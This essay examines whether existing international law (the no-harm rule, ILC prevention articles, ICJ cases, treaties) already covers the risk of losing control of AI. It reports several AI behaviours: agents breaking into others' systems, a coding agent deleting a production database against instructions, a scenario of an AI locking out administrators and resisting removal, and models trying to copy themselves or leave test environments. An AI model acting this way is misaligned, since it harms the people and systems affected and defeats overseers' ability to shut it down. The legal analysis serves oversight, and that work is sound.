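# Does general international law already cover the risk of losing control of AI?

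## What loss of control means, and what it would take for the law to cover it

International law, the body of rules that governs how states deal with one another, mostly predates practical concern about AI and has no separate branch for AI systems that escape human direction. That possibility now appears in government reports and legislation as "loss of control". Some lawyers hold that old, general rules already oblige states to guard against it, while others think states need new ones. Part of this disagreement is real, but part arises because people speak loosely about "loss of control" and about whether the law "covers" it.

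Loss of control here means a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer does not meet this definition, because it is still under human control. Nor does a program that acts outside human control until an engineer stops it a minute later, because control is readily regained. Loss of control became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Tsvetelina van Benthem (2026), writing on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, lists these incidents in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*.

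### Two official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines loss of control narrowly. AI systems must be running "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The definition therefore excludes a case in which thieves steal a model and run it for their own ends, because the thieves would control it even though its developer would not.

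The European Union sets a lower bar, at least on paper. The European Commission describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always consider, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It defines the risk as arising from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require the loss to be lasting or expensive, so read literally, it would cover an agent that ignores an instruction once and then stops when told to.

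In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue against such a literal reading. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic" risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One disobedient agent does not have that impact. The Code's recitals support this argument because they require doubts about the list of risks to be resolved using the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code and the Safety Report are therefore closer than their wording suggests, but a large, quickly reversible failure could count as loss of control under the Code and would not under the Safety Report.

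The 2025 edition of the Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but very expensive. The 2026 edition's wording includes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase, so two current international documents differ on the point. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition than either, which includes a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the Safety Report's definition for planning emergency responses and acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one.

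The documents also differ in the kinds of loss they cover. The Safety Report focuses on "active" loss, in which an AI system undermines the people overseeing it. It treats separately "passive" loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. The Singapore document includes both. Active loss is easier for a lawyer to deal with because it usually has a beginning, a system and a place where somebody was running that system. Passive loss may have none of these, and there may be no single government that let it happen.

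*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic criticism, that the literature seldom explains what control is before discussing its loss. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees and is always held by someone at a particular level. For example, a company may lose control of an AI agent while the government can still cut the power to the building. The definition is broader than the law needs, since it would also count many ordinary failures that long predate advanced AI as losses of control. But it is still useful in a legal argument to ask whose control has been lost, because the duties at issue fall on states, and a state may have means of stopping a system that its developer lacks.

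Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, with some finding extreme scenarios implausible and others taking human extinction seriously. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, the Safety Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these 12 they derived three degrees of loss of control, distinguished by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

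- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to stop. A coding agent deleted a company's entire production database although its instructions were to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
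- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects everyone. The example is human extinction, which is how 4 of the 12 scenarios end.

Under this scheme, deviation does not count as loss of control proper, which starts at about $1.4 billion of damage. That figure is adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. All 12 scenarios exceed it, the lowest at around $30 billion.

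The lines between the three degrees are less reliable than the general idea. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both measures, and their two-dimensional graph really shows only one dimension. An American threshold is also a poor guide to what would be grave for a small country. The top category is narrower than it looks. Gruetzemacher notes that humanity could lose control irreversibly without going extinct, for instance if it survived but was permanently marginal. The Safety Report plainly counts that outcome as loss of control, but where it fits in the three-degree scheme is less certain.

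The degrees of loss of control matter legally because the remedies differ. Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends different legal obligations for each degree. One state could in principle demand compensation from another after a bounded event, but after a strict one there would be nobody to pay or claim it.

### Where a legal duty would come from

Anyone who claims that a state has a legal duty must be able to identify its source. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' principal court, lists three main sources. Treaties are agreements between states, and they bind only the states that join them. Customary law consists of binding rules that form when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The belief is essential. Governments consistently roll out red carpets for visiting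 presidents, but this practice is not customary law because no government thinks it is legally required. General principles are basic legal ideas such as good faith.

General international law is the set of rules that bind all states, whatever treaties they have signed. It consists mostly of custom and general principles. A government that hosts a leading AI company could decline to join an AI treaty, but a customary rule would bind it anyway, with a narrow exception for states that objected persistently while the rule was forming. However, custom has no single agreed text, so states can argue at length about what it requires.

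The kind of duty a rule creates also matters. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a particular outcome. For example, a state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy its stockpile, and sincerely trying to do so is not enough. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make proper efforts, whatever the outcome. Lawyers measure those efforts by a standard called due diligence, which requires a state to do what one could reasonably expect of it in the circumstances.

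The dispute centres on the no-harm rule, the customary duty of states to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. It is an obligation of conduct. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and damaged a neighbouring country, the neighbour would therefore have to show that the host state had failed to take reasonable care, not just that the system had escaped. By the same logic, a host government that had never looked at what the laboratory was doing could not excuse itself by saying that the laboratory was private.

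### Why the law reaches companies through states

Private companies build most of the AI systems in question, and international law places few duties directly on companies and none on AI systems. The no-harm rule, for example, binds the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but not OpenAI itself. A state is responsible for private conduct mainly when it directed or controlled that conduct. Otherwise, it is responsible for its own failure to regulate or supervise.

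Climate change law shows how international law can reach companies through states. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the ICJ found that states must protect the climate system from greenhouse gases, including by regulating private actors, according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations in respect of climate change*. The duty rests on governments even though the emitters are largely companies. An argument about loss of control would likewise have to start from a state's duty and reach companies through national law.

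Van Benthem raises a case that needs no such detour, because the state itself has deployed the system. A state might use an AI model to defend its own networks, and the model might, without its operators' knowledge, mount an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. She observes that the 2026 incidents have so far involved relations between companies, or between companies and governments, not between states.

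Because the law would apply through host states, much depends on very few governments. Stix and colleagues note that strict loss of control could begin in one country, or a handful, and affect every other country. Most states would have to rely on regulators in other countries.

### Three questions in the word "covered"

The claim that international law covers loss of control can mean several things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions. This section separates three of them. The division is a way to organise the dispute, not a doctrine that courts apply. Suppose an AI agent developed in one country copies itself out of its developer's servers and paralyses another country's ports.

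**Does a rule apply?** A rule applies if it was in force and governed what the first country did, or failed to do, about the developer. It can apply even if nobody had AI in mind when it formed, just as a duty to drive carefully applies to a new type of car.

**Is the rule specific enough to follow?** A rule may apply and still give a government little guidance. A duty to "take reasonable care", for example, doesn't specify which tests a regulator should require or when it should forbid a release. The EU Code is more specific. Companies that sign it commit to identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, reduce them if they are not, and report the measures to the EU's AI Office, all with deadlines tied to a model's release. But the Code is voluntary, covers only one region, and applies to companies rather than governments.

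**Can the law be enforced before the harm?** The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its advisory opinions are not binding. Much of the law on state responsibility concerns what a state owes after it has done wrong. That may be tolerable when money can repair the damage, but it is no use against an outcome nobody recovers from. In the gravest cases, enforcement therefore depends on whether other states can act on a breach in time.

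The answers can differ, because a rule can apply without being definite, or be definite but have no means of enforcement.

### The two views

On the coverage view, general international law already applies to the risk of losing control of AI, because its rules concern state behaviour rather than particular technologies. Courts and governments can adapt those rules to the new risk, so no new legal category is needed.

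On the gap view, existing law does not cover this risk, or covers it too vaguely or too late to be useful, so states need to agree on new rules specifically for it.

Most writing on the coverage side is about AI in general. An article in Just Security, for example, argues that most international rules are general or flexible enough to accommodate new technology through "evolutionary interpretation", which means reading existing rules in light of later developments. Applying that argument to systems that nobody controls needs a separate defence. An author's sense of urgency is also not a reliable sign of which side they are on. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. That fits most naturally with the gap view, but a lawyer who thinks the existing rules are sufficient could also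 want governments to spell them out quickly.

The gap view includes three positions, one for each question. One lawyer may hold that no rule applies at all. Another may accept that the no-harm rule applies but object that it is too vague to guide a regulator. A third may find the rule clear enough but expect it to take effect only after the damage has occurred. Refuting one of these positions may not refute the other two.

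## The case from the duty to prevent harm to other states

The coverage view's main argument rests on each state's control over its own territory. Only the United States may police what happens in California, but other states can be harmed by it, so the United States owes them reasonable care to prevent that harm. Arbitrators and judges have applied this idea to warships, smelter fumes, sea mines and factory waste. An AI system that escaped its developer and shut down hospitals abroad would be another danger leaving a state's territory. If the argument is right, the state that hosts the developer already has a duty to guard against this, and no new treaty is needed.

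Extending the argument to loss of control is an inference, and some steps in it are firmer than others.

### The cases behind the duty

During the American Civil War, British yards built vessels that later attacked US merchant ships. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal held Britain responsible for failing to detain them, as Kreuzer (2024) recounts in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*. The two governments had disagreed about what due diligence meant. Britain defined it as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted care "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state concerned. The tribunal leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking a state's obligation to amend its laws when they are too weak. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of jurists that codifies international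 law, describes the dispute in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

By the reasoning used to criticise Britain, a government that hosts an AI company could not excuse itself by pointing out that its statutes gave regulators no power over AI. But the award rested on the law of neutrality, which governs states that stay out of a war, so it did not establish a general duty. The US Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Arjona* (1887), a case about forged foreign banknotes. It held that the law of nations requires every government to use due diligence to prevent wrongs against other nations from being committed within its territory.

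**Island of Palmas (1928).** The United States and the Netherlands both claimed a small island between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia. The arbitrator, Max Huber, awarded it to the Netherlands, which had long exercised authority there. He wrote that a state has the exclusive right to act as a state within its territory, and that this right brings a duty to protect the rights of other states there, especially their "integrity and inviolability". His reason was that if only the Netherlands may police the island, nobody else can stop people there from injuring foreigners. Neither side had complained of cross-border harm, so the award did not rule on it.

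The Trail Smelter arbitration, decided in 1941, concerned a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about ten miles north of the US border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted into Washington State and damaged crops, trees and soil, according to a case summary by the UN Environment Programme. In 1931 a joint commission put the damage at $350,000, which Canada agreed to pay, but the pollution continued and the two governments went to arbitration. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing".

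The polluter in that case was a private company, yet the duty fell on Canada. Although the smelter had caused no new damage since the tribunal's previous award in 1938, the tribunal placed it under permanent controls to prevent future damage and required compensation if damage recurred. No international tribunal has come much closer to writing safety rules for a private plant. The tribunal could do this because it had excellent evidence, including what it called probably the most thorough study ever made of an area polluted by industrial smoke. Nobody could offer comparable evidence about an AI escape that had not yet happened.

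In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its territorial waters, although Britain could not prove that Albania had laid them. The ships had struck the mines in 1946, with heavy loss of life. Under the Corfu Channel principle, which comes from this case, a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The principle isn't limited to a particular type of harm.

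The case also dealt with what a government has to know. Kreuzer reads it as holding that "constructive" knowledge is enough, meaning that Albania ought to have known of the danger, whether or not it did. The judgment is a little narrower. The judges inferred that Albania did know, because nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania noticing. They also held that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there, and a government accused of ignoring a dangerous AI project would rely on that holding.

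**Pulp Mills (2010).** Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not informed it properly, as a treaty between them required, and that the mills would pollute the river. The ICJ agreed that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly. It did not find that the one mill in operation had caused unlawful pollution, and it let the mill keep running.

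In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ described prevention as a customary rule under which a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities in its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The court added that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it skips an environmental impact assessment for an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. A state can therefore be at fault for not assessing the risk, whatever the assessment would have found. In 2015 the ICJ extended the underlying principle from industrial projects to proposed activities generally, as it recalled in its 2025 climate opinion.

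Governments have occasionally accepted this kind of responsibility without a court ruling. In 1986 chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz poisoned the Rhine, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. An accident at an AI company that the host state had barely supervised would look rather similar.

The cases support the coverage view unevenly. Huber's remark was an aside, *Trail Smelter* concerned fumes, and *Pulp Mills* concerned a river. *Corfu Channel* has the broadest principle, but it concerned a particular minefield in a strait that Albania watched closely. To argue that the duty covers loss of control of AI, a lawyer has to combine the broad wording of *Corfu Channel* with the detailed requirements of the environmental cases. Whether states accept that combination outside environmental law is disputed.

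### The 2001 articles on prevention

In 2001, the ILC set out a procedure for meeting the duty in 19 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles are not a treaty, so their legal force depends on how far they reflect custom. Pemmaraju (2023), the ILC's former special rapporteur on the topic, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them, and Kreuzer observes that states have repeatedly commended them without adopting them. In 2025, the ICJ supported them on at least one point by quoting the ILC's commentary on how much care a well-resourced state owes.

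The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of causing significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state "through their physical consequences". How that limit applies to software is contested. The ILC considered attaching a list of dangerous activities but decided against it, partly because changing technology would soon make any list out of date. This helps the case that the articles cover AI, because the fact that they don't mention it doesn't show that they exclude it. The ILC also noted that an activity can start out safe and become risky later, for instance when scientists discover a weakness in a structure. The duty to prevent harm applies from that point.

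#### How the articles measure risk

The articles define risk as the combined effect of the probability of an accident and the size of the harm it would do. The definition covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious.

Suppose that one activity has a 1% chance of harming ten million people in a neighbouring country and another has a 90% chance of harming a hundred. The simplest way to combine probability and size is to multiply them:

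- 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 people harmed on average
- 0.90 × 100 = 90 people harmed on average

By this measure the first activity is about 1,100 times as risky as the second, although it has a 99% chance of harming nobody. Its probability of causing harm would have to drop to nine in a million for the two to be equally risky. Both activities fall within the articles, the first because it has a low probability of causing disastrous harm and the second because it has a high probability of causing significant harm. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of harming a hundred people would fall outside them, because the ILC excluded very low probabilities of harm that is significant but not disastrous.

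This part of the articles is the most useful for anyone worried about loss of control, because a government that thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely must also consider how bad it would be. But the ILC never said to multiply probability by severity, and it set no minimum probability for disasters. The articles therefore don't settle whether a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people, which averages out to eight deaths, counts as a risk. The main safeguard against far-fetched scenarios is that risk is defined objectively, as the possible harm that a "properly informed observer" saw or ought to have seen. This means a government's own ignorance is no excuse, but somebody else's speculation is not enough to establish a risk. The 1% in the example is also hard to defend, because engineers can estimate how often dams fail from the record of dams, but there is no such record for strict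 loss of control.

#### What the state must do about it

Once an activity is risky enough, the articles set out a sequence of steps for the state where it takes place.

The state must first require operators to get its permission for the activity (*authorisation*). This requirement applies to private companies as well as public bodies, to activities already under way when a state takes on the articles, and to any major change. The ILC's examples of a major change include the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. If the operator breaks the terms of its permission, the state must act and, where necessary, withdraw that permission. For private activities, the state must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, but it doesn't have to run the operation itself.

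The state must base its decision to give permission on a risk assessment that covers possible harm abroad. The company may carry out the assessment, but the ILC presumed that the state would appoint an authority to evaluate it and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The articles leave the content of the assessment to national law, so a state could formally comply with a superficial one, at least until somebody challenged it as careless.

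If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must next *notify* the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and hold off its decision for up to six months while they reply. This procedure suits a dam better than an AI model, because AI companies often release new models less than six months apart, and an agent on the internet could affect almost every country, so a government might have to notify nearly all of them. The articles also let a state withhold information vital to national security or industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares what it can. Much of what another government would want to know about a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) could fall under that exception.

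Any of the states involved can then ask for *consultation* on preventive measures. The states must negotiate in good faith, but those affected have no veto. If talks fail, the host state may go ahead, provided it takes the affected states' interests into account.

Finally, the articles require *emergency planning*. The host state must prepare contingency plans, where appropriate together with the states at risk and international organisations, and in an emergency it must warn those states without delay. Planning matters more for loss of control than for most hazards because an AI system, unlike a chemical spill, may resist removal and become harder to stop the longer it is unclear who should act.

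The standard of due diligence underlies all these steps. The ILC described it as the care expected of a good government, in proportion to the hazard. Very dangerous activities require much more care in designing policies and much more vigour in enforcing them. A state must also keep up with technology and science, because care that was reasonable ten years ago may not be reasonable now.

### What the ICJ added in 2025

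The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 is the fullest recent account of what the duty requires. The judges were unanimous, and the American Society of International Law counts only five unanimous advisory opinions in the Court's nearly 80-year history. The opinion concerns harm to the environment, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy.

Much of the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change confirms the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, including the duties to assess risks and to notify and consult other states. According to the opinion, a state must have a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant in making it work. A state must also actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious a harm is, though the judges made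 allowances for states that lack the means. By analogy, a rich government that hosted an AI company but employed nobody able to evaluate the company's models would already struggle to show that it had met this duty, even if the models caused no harm.

The judges also held that non-binding standards can help determine what due diligence requires. This could matter a good deal for AI, where most detailed standards are voluntary. For example, if most leading developers followed the methods in the EU's Code of Practice, a claimant could cite the Code as evidence of what reasonable care requires, and a host state that required nothing similar would have to explain why.

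Under the ICJ's opinion, the standard of due diligence becomes more demanding as the possible harm becomes more probable and more serious. A commentary from the University of Auckland describes the resulting standard for climate change as "stringent" due diligence. The same label does not necessarily apply to loss of control, because the judges linked the higher standard to generally recognised scientific evidence that significant harm was highly probable, and they relied on the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. AI has no equivalent body of findings, and experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is. Only the seriousness of the harm carries over easily. That still raises the standard under the ICJ's approach, but it is unclear by how much. New knowledge can raise it further, so each well-documented escape by an AI system weakens a government's position.

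The opinion is more favorable to claimants where many parties contribute to the harm. Many states and companies contribute to climate change, and no single emission causes it, but the judges held that the duty still applies, even where it is difficult to identify one state's share of responsibility. That reasoning might help with passive loss of control, but the analogy would be weak because growing dependence on AI, unlike greenhouse gases, mostly can't be measured.

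The judges also held that states must cooperate by making good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, though states do not have to conclude treaties. Applied to AI, this would mean that a host state could reject a particular treaty but could not lawfully refuse to discuss the problem at all.

### Carrying the duty over to AI

*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) is the most detailed application of these rules to AI. Coco and Dias wrote the chapter in 2021 for a handbook on warfare, and their main examples are facial recognition, disinformation and autonomous weapons. They do not discuss loss of control as such, but they note that people supervising an autonomous system may lack the time and awareness to regain control of it.

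Their starting point is that due diligence is a standard of conduct found in many different duties, and that lawyers have wasted effort on whether to call it a principle or an obligation. What matters is how far a state must go to prevent, stop or redress harm. Two of the duties are general enough to cover AI of every kind. Kreuzer treats them as a single rule, but Coco and Dias keep them apart because they work differently:

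| | Corfu Channel principle | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An act contrary to another state's rights, coming from the host's territory | A risk of harm across a border, even from a lawful activity |
| Threshold | No separate test of how grave the harm is | The harm must be significant |
| Knowledge | The host knew, or should have known, of the act | It is enough that a risk exists and that science can reveal it |

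They add that a state breaches either duty only once harm has occurred, which other lawyers dispute.

If the AI agent copies itself out of its developer's servers and paralyses another country's ports, the victim state could rely on both the no-harm rule and the Corfu Channel principle. The no-harm rule is more useful for the period before the escape. The host government has no wrongful act to know about yet, but the risk that such systems escape may already be known, and a known risk is enough to require care. The Corfu Channel principle is more useful after the escape. Once the host learns that the agent is running on computers in its territory and attacking foreign ports, it has to take the steps available to stop the agent, even if the developer broke no domestic law.

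Coco and Dias make the ambitious argument that a state should be taken to know that using AI in situations it was not trained for may cause harm, because it is well documented that AI can fail in them. In their example, state A lets its companies use facial recognition software on ethnic groups in state B that the software was not trained to recognise. State A should have known that this could violate the rights of state B and its people. Extended to loss of control, the argument would be that governments have now read reports of agents leaving their test environments, so they should know that more capable agents might do worse.

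This argument may be too broad. If general awareness that AI sometimes fails counts as knowledge, every government knows about every AI accident in advance, and the requirement of knowledge excludes nothing. The knowledge attributed to Albania was much more specific, because it concerned a particular minefield. The argument is more persuasive when the warning concerns a particular kind of system, as when a company's safety test shows that its own model tried to copy itself and a regulator receives the results. The problem is smaller under the no-harm rule, because a state must look for risks rather than wait for reports. Coco and Dias think even the slightest chance of malfunction calls for the utmost care in the most dangerous uses, such as AI that controls power systems in nuclear facilities.

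The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, takes a similar position on AI agents in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an essay for Just Security. Unlike Coco and Dias, it names loss of control among the risks. It says international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents in their territory. This duty would protect foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign states, and would cover malfunction as well as misuse.

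The Partnership qualifies the central claim of the coverage view with "arguably", and concedes that international accountability for the harm agents do "is not a given". One reason it gives is that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. That would defeat a claim that the state itself had attacked somebody, but it does little to weaken a claim under the no-harm rule, which makes a state responsible for its own carelessness. A second reason is that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, while agents may behave unpredictably. This is a more serious problem for loss of control, since the worst cases may be the ones nobody expected. The Partnership also points out that there is no central enforcement body and that political divisions often stop the UN Security Council from acting. Its position is therefore that the duty probably exists, but that a state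 which breaches it may well face no consequences.

A company may have its headquarters in one country and run its models in a data centre in another. The ILC treated territory as the main test of which state owes the duty, but also covered activities under a state's jurisdiction or control elsewhere. Where several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply. On that reading, both countries would owe a duty of care, and neither would be excused because the other owed one too. The measures each could reasonably take would differ, since the country where the company is based can regulate how it trains and tests its models, while the country with the data centre can disconnect the machines.

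### What a host state would have to do

No court has spelled out these duties for AI. If the coverage view is right, however, a well-resourced state that hosts a frontier developer would have roughly the duties listed below. They come from applying the 2001 articles and the climate opinion to the risk of losing control, with technical measures taken from Coco and Dias.

1. Find out which companies in its territory are building systems that could escape control, and keep checking, because the duty to identify dangerous activities is a continuing one.
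2. Give a public authority legal power over those companies and enough technical staff to use it, and amend the law when it proves too weak.
3. Require permission before a company begins an activity that carries this risk, which may mean before training or internal use and not only before public release. Require permission again after a major change, such as giving an existing model unsupervised access to the internet.
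4. Base each decision on a risk assessment that includes harm abroad. For loss of control, this would have to cover whether the system can copy itself, evade monitoring or resist shutdown. The company may run the tests, but the authority has to evaluate them.
5. Insist on technical safeguards, such as a way for operators to override the system and automatic deactivation when a critical safety feature degrades. The operators need enough training to recognise when to intervene.
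6. Monitor the system after approval, with independent audits, and suspend or withdraw permission if the company breaks its terms.
7. Notify the states that a serious failure would probably affect, and send them the assessment, holding back only what national security or trade secrets require.
8. Consult those states in good faith when they ask, and take their interests into account even if the talks fail.
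9. Prepare an emergency plan with other governments and with the companies that own the data centres. It should settle in advance who can order a shutdown, who can cut network access, and whom to call abroad at three in the morning.
10. If a system does escape, warn the states in danger immediately and give them whatever information would help them to protect themselves, even if it embarrasses the developer.

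## The case from existing treaties, human rights and precaution

Unlike the no-harm rule, treaties have agreed texts, and nearly every government has joined some that are worded broadly enough to cover technology their drafters never saw. A lawyer who wants to apply such a treaty to loss of control of AI has to show that its wording already covers the problem, and that reading it this way doesn't amount to amending it.

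### How an old treaty reaches a new technology

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) set out how to interpret a treaty. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader must also consider what the parties have since agreed the treaty means, how they have applied it, and any other rules of international law that apply between them. Under Article 32, the reader may consult the drafting history to confirm the result, or to settle the meaning where Article 31 leaves it obscure or absurd. The ICJ treats both articles as customary international law, so they also govern the treaties of the United States, which never ratified the Vienna Convention.

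The articles leave open whether a term's "ordinary meaning" is its meaning when the treaty was signed or its meaning now. The ICJ dealt with this in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009). Under an 1858 treaty, the San Juan river belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica has a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this covered only the transport of goods, while Costa Rica argued that it also covered carrying tourists.

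The Court sided with Costa Rica. It reasoned that the two governments must have known that the meaning of a generic term like "commerce" was likely to change, and that they had made a treaty with no end date. When both conditions hold, the Court presumes that the parties intended the term to evolve, and reads it in its present sense. Lawyers call this evolutionary interpretation. In theory it is faithful to the original bargain, because the parties accepted in advance that the meaning would change. The Court still did not let Costa Rica use the river to supply its police posts, because that was not commerce even in the modern sense.

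Judge Leonid Skotnikov accepted the result on tourism but not the reasoning. He relied instead on practice, because Nicaragua had let tourist boats through for years. A lawyer would have trouble making the same argument about AI, because there is hardly any state practice on loss of control.

Technology neutrality is the simpler idea that a rule about conduct applies whatever device people use. The usual authority is the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the UN Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed", and that the principles protecting civilians in war cover future weapons as well as past ones. Most of those principles are older than the atomic bomb, but they still applied to it because they concern what armies do to people.

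Two other parts of the opinion fit the coverage view less well. Some states argued that old treaties against poisoned weapons and asphyxiating gases also banned nuclear weapons, since radiation poisons people. The Court disagreed, because states had always understood those treaties to mean weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. And although the judges agreed that the general rules applied to nuclear weapons, the Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use such weapons in extreme self-defence, with its own survival at stake.

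### Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

Amending a treaty requires the agreement of its parties, and a state that rejects an amendment normally remains bound by the original terms. If a court changed a treaty while claiming only to interpret it, it would bind governments to terms they never accepted.

In *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights set a limit on how far it could reinterpret a treaty. An Irish couple could not marry because Irish law did not allow the man to divorce his first wife. They argued that the right to marry in the European Convention on Human Rights had come to include a right to divorce. The judges agreed that they should read the convention in light of present-day conditions, but held that they could not derive from it a right that was not there at the outset, particularly when the drafters had left it out on purpose. The International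 Law Commission was similarly cautious in 2018, concluding that states have not generally recognised a power to amend treaties through practice alone.

Under these authorities, a court can apply a general treaty term to something new but can't add an obligation that the treaty lacks. For example, the word "telecommunication" can cover messages between AI agents. But a court can't read a duty to license the training of AI models into a telecommunications treaty, because nothing in such a treaty concerns how anyone builds a model. Many cases are less clear, and a determined lawyer can usually present a change to a treaty as an interpretation of it.

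### The telecommunications treaty

The Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the world's communications networks, is a good test of the method. It has no end date and its terms are generic. Its definition of telecommunication plainly includes the internet, since it covers the transmission of signals or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems.

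Article 38 requires member states to safeguard the channels and installations for international telecommunications within their jurisdiction. If an escaped AI agent were disabling internet exchanges or the landing stations of undersea cables, the state where they are located would have to protect them. In a paragraph added in 1998, the members also "recognise the necessity" of practical measures to stop electrical apparatus "of all kinds" from disrupting telecommunication installations in other countries, which is weaker wording than "shall". A data centre is certainly electrical apparatus, but it is much more doubtful that the paragraph covers the software running inside it, because the wording fits electrical interference better than a cyberattack.

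The treaty's main advantage is that more than 190 states belong to it, including the United States and China. But Article 38 protects networks, not the people and businesses that depend on them. It would not cover an agent that emptied foreign bank accounts over a working network, and an escaped agent would generally need the network to keep working. Article 34 may be more useful, because it lets a state cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security. It doesn't require states to act, but a government could use it to disconnect a data centre in an emergency.

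### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius. The treaty addresses AI directly, so applying it to AI doesn't require evolutionary interpretation. Its parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, using measures that reflect the severity and probability of harm. They must provide for adequate oversight of AI systems and for accountability when things go wrong, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. None of these provisions mentions loss of control, but a state could reasonably conclude that "adequate" oversight of a powerful AI agent includes the ability to shut it down.

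The exclusions in Article 3 are the main difficulty. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", which covers much of the period that matters most for loss of control, when a company is training a model or testing it internally. The research exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights. A lawyer could argue that a test with live internet access meets this condition, since an agent that escaped might reach a hospital's computers.

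The rules for private companies are looser than those for public bodies. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the lack of clarity about private actors threatens legal certainty, because they build so much of the technology.

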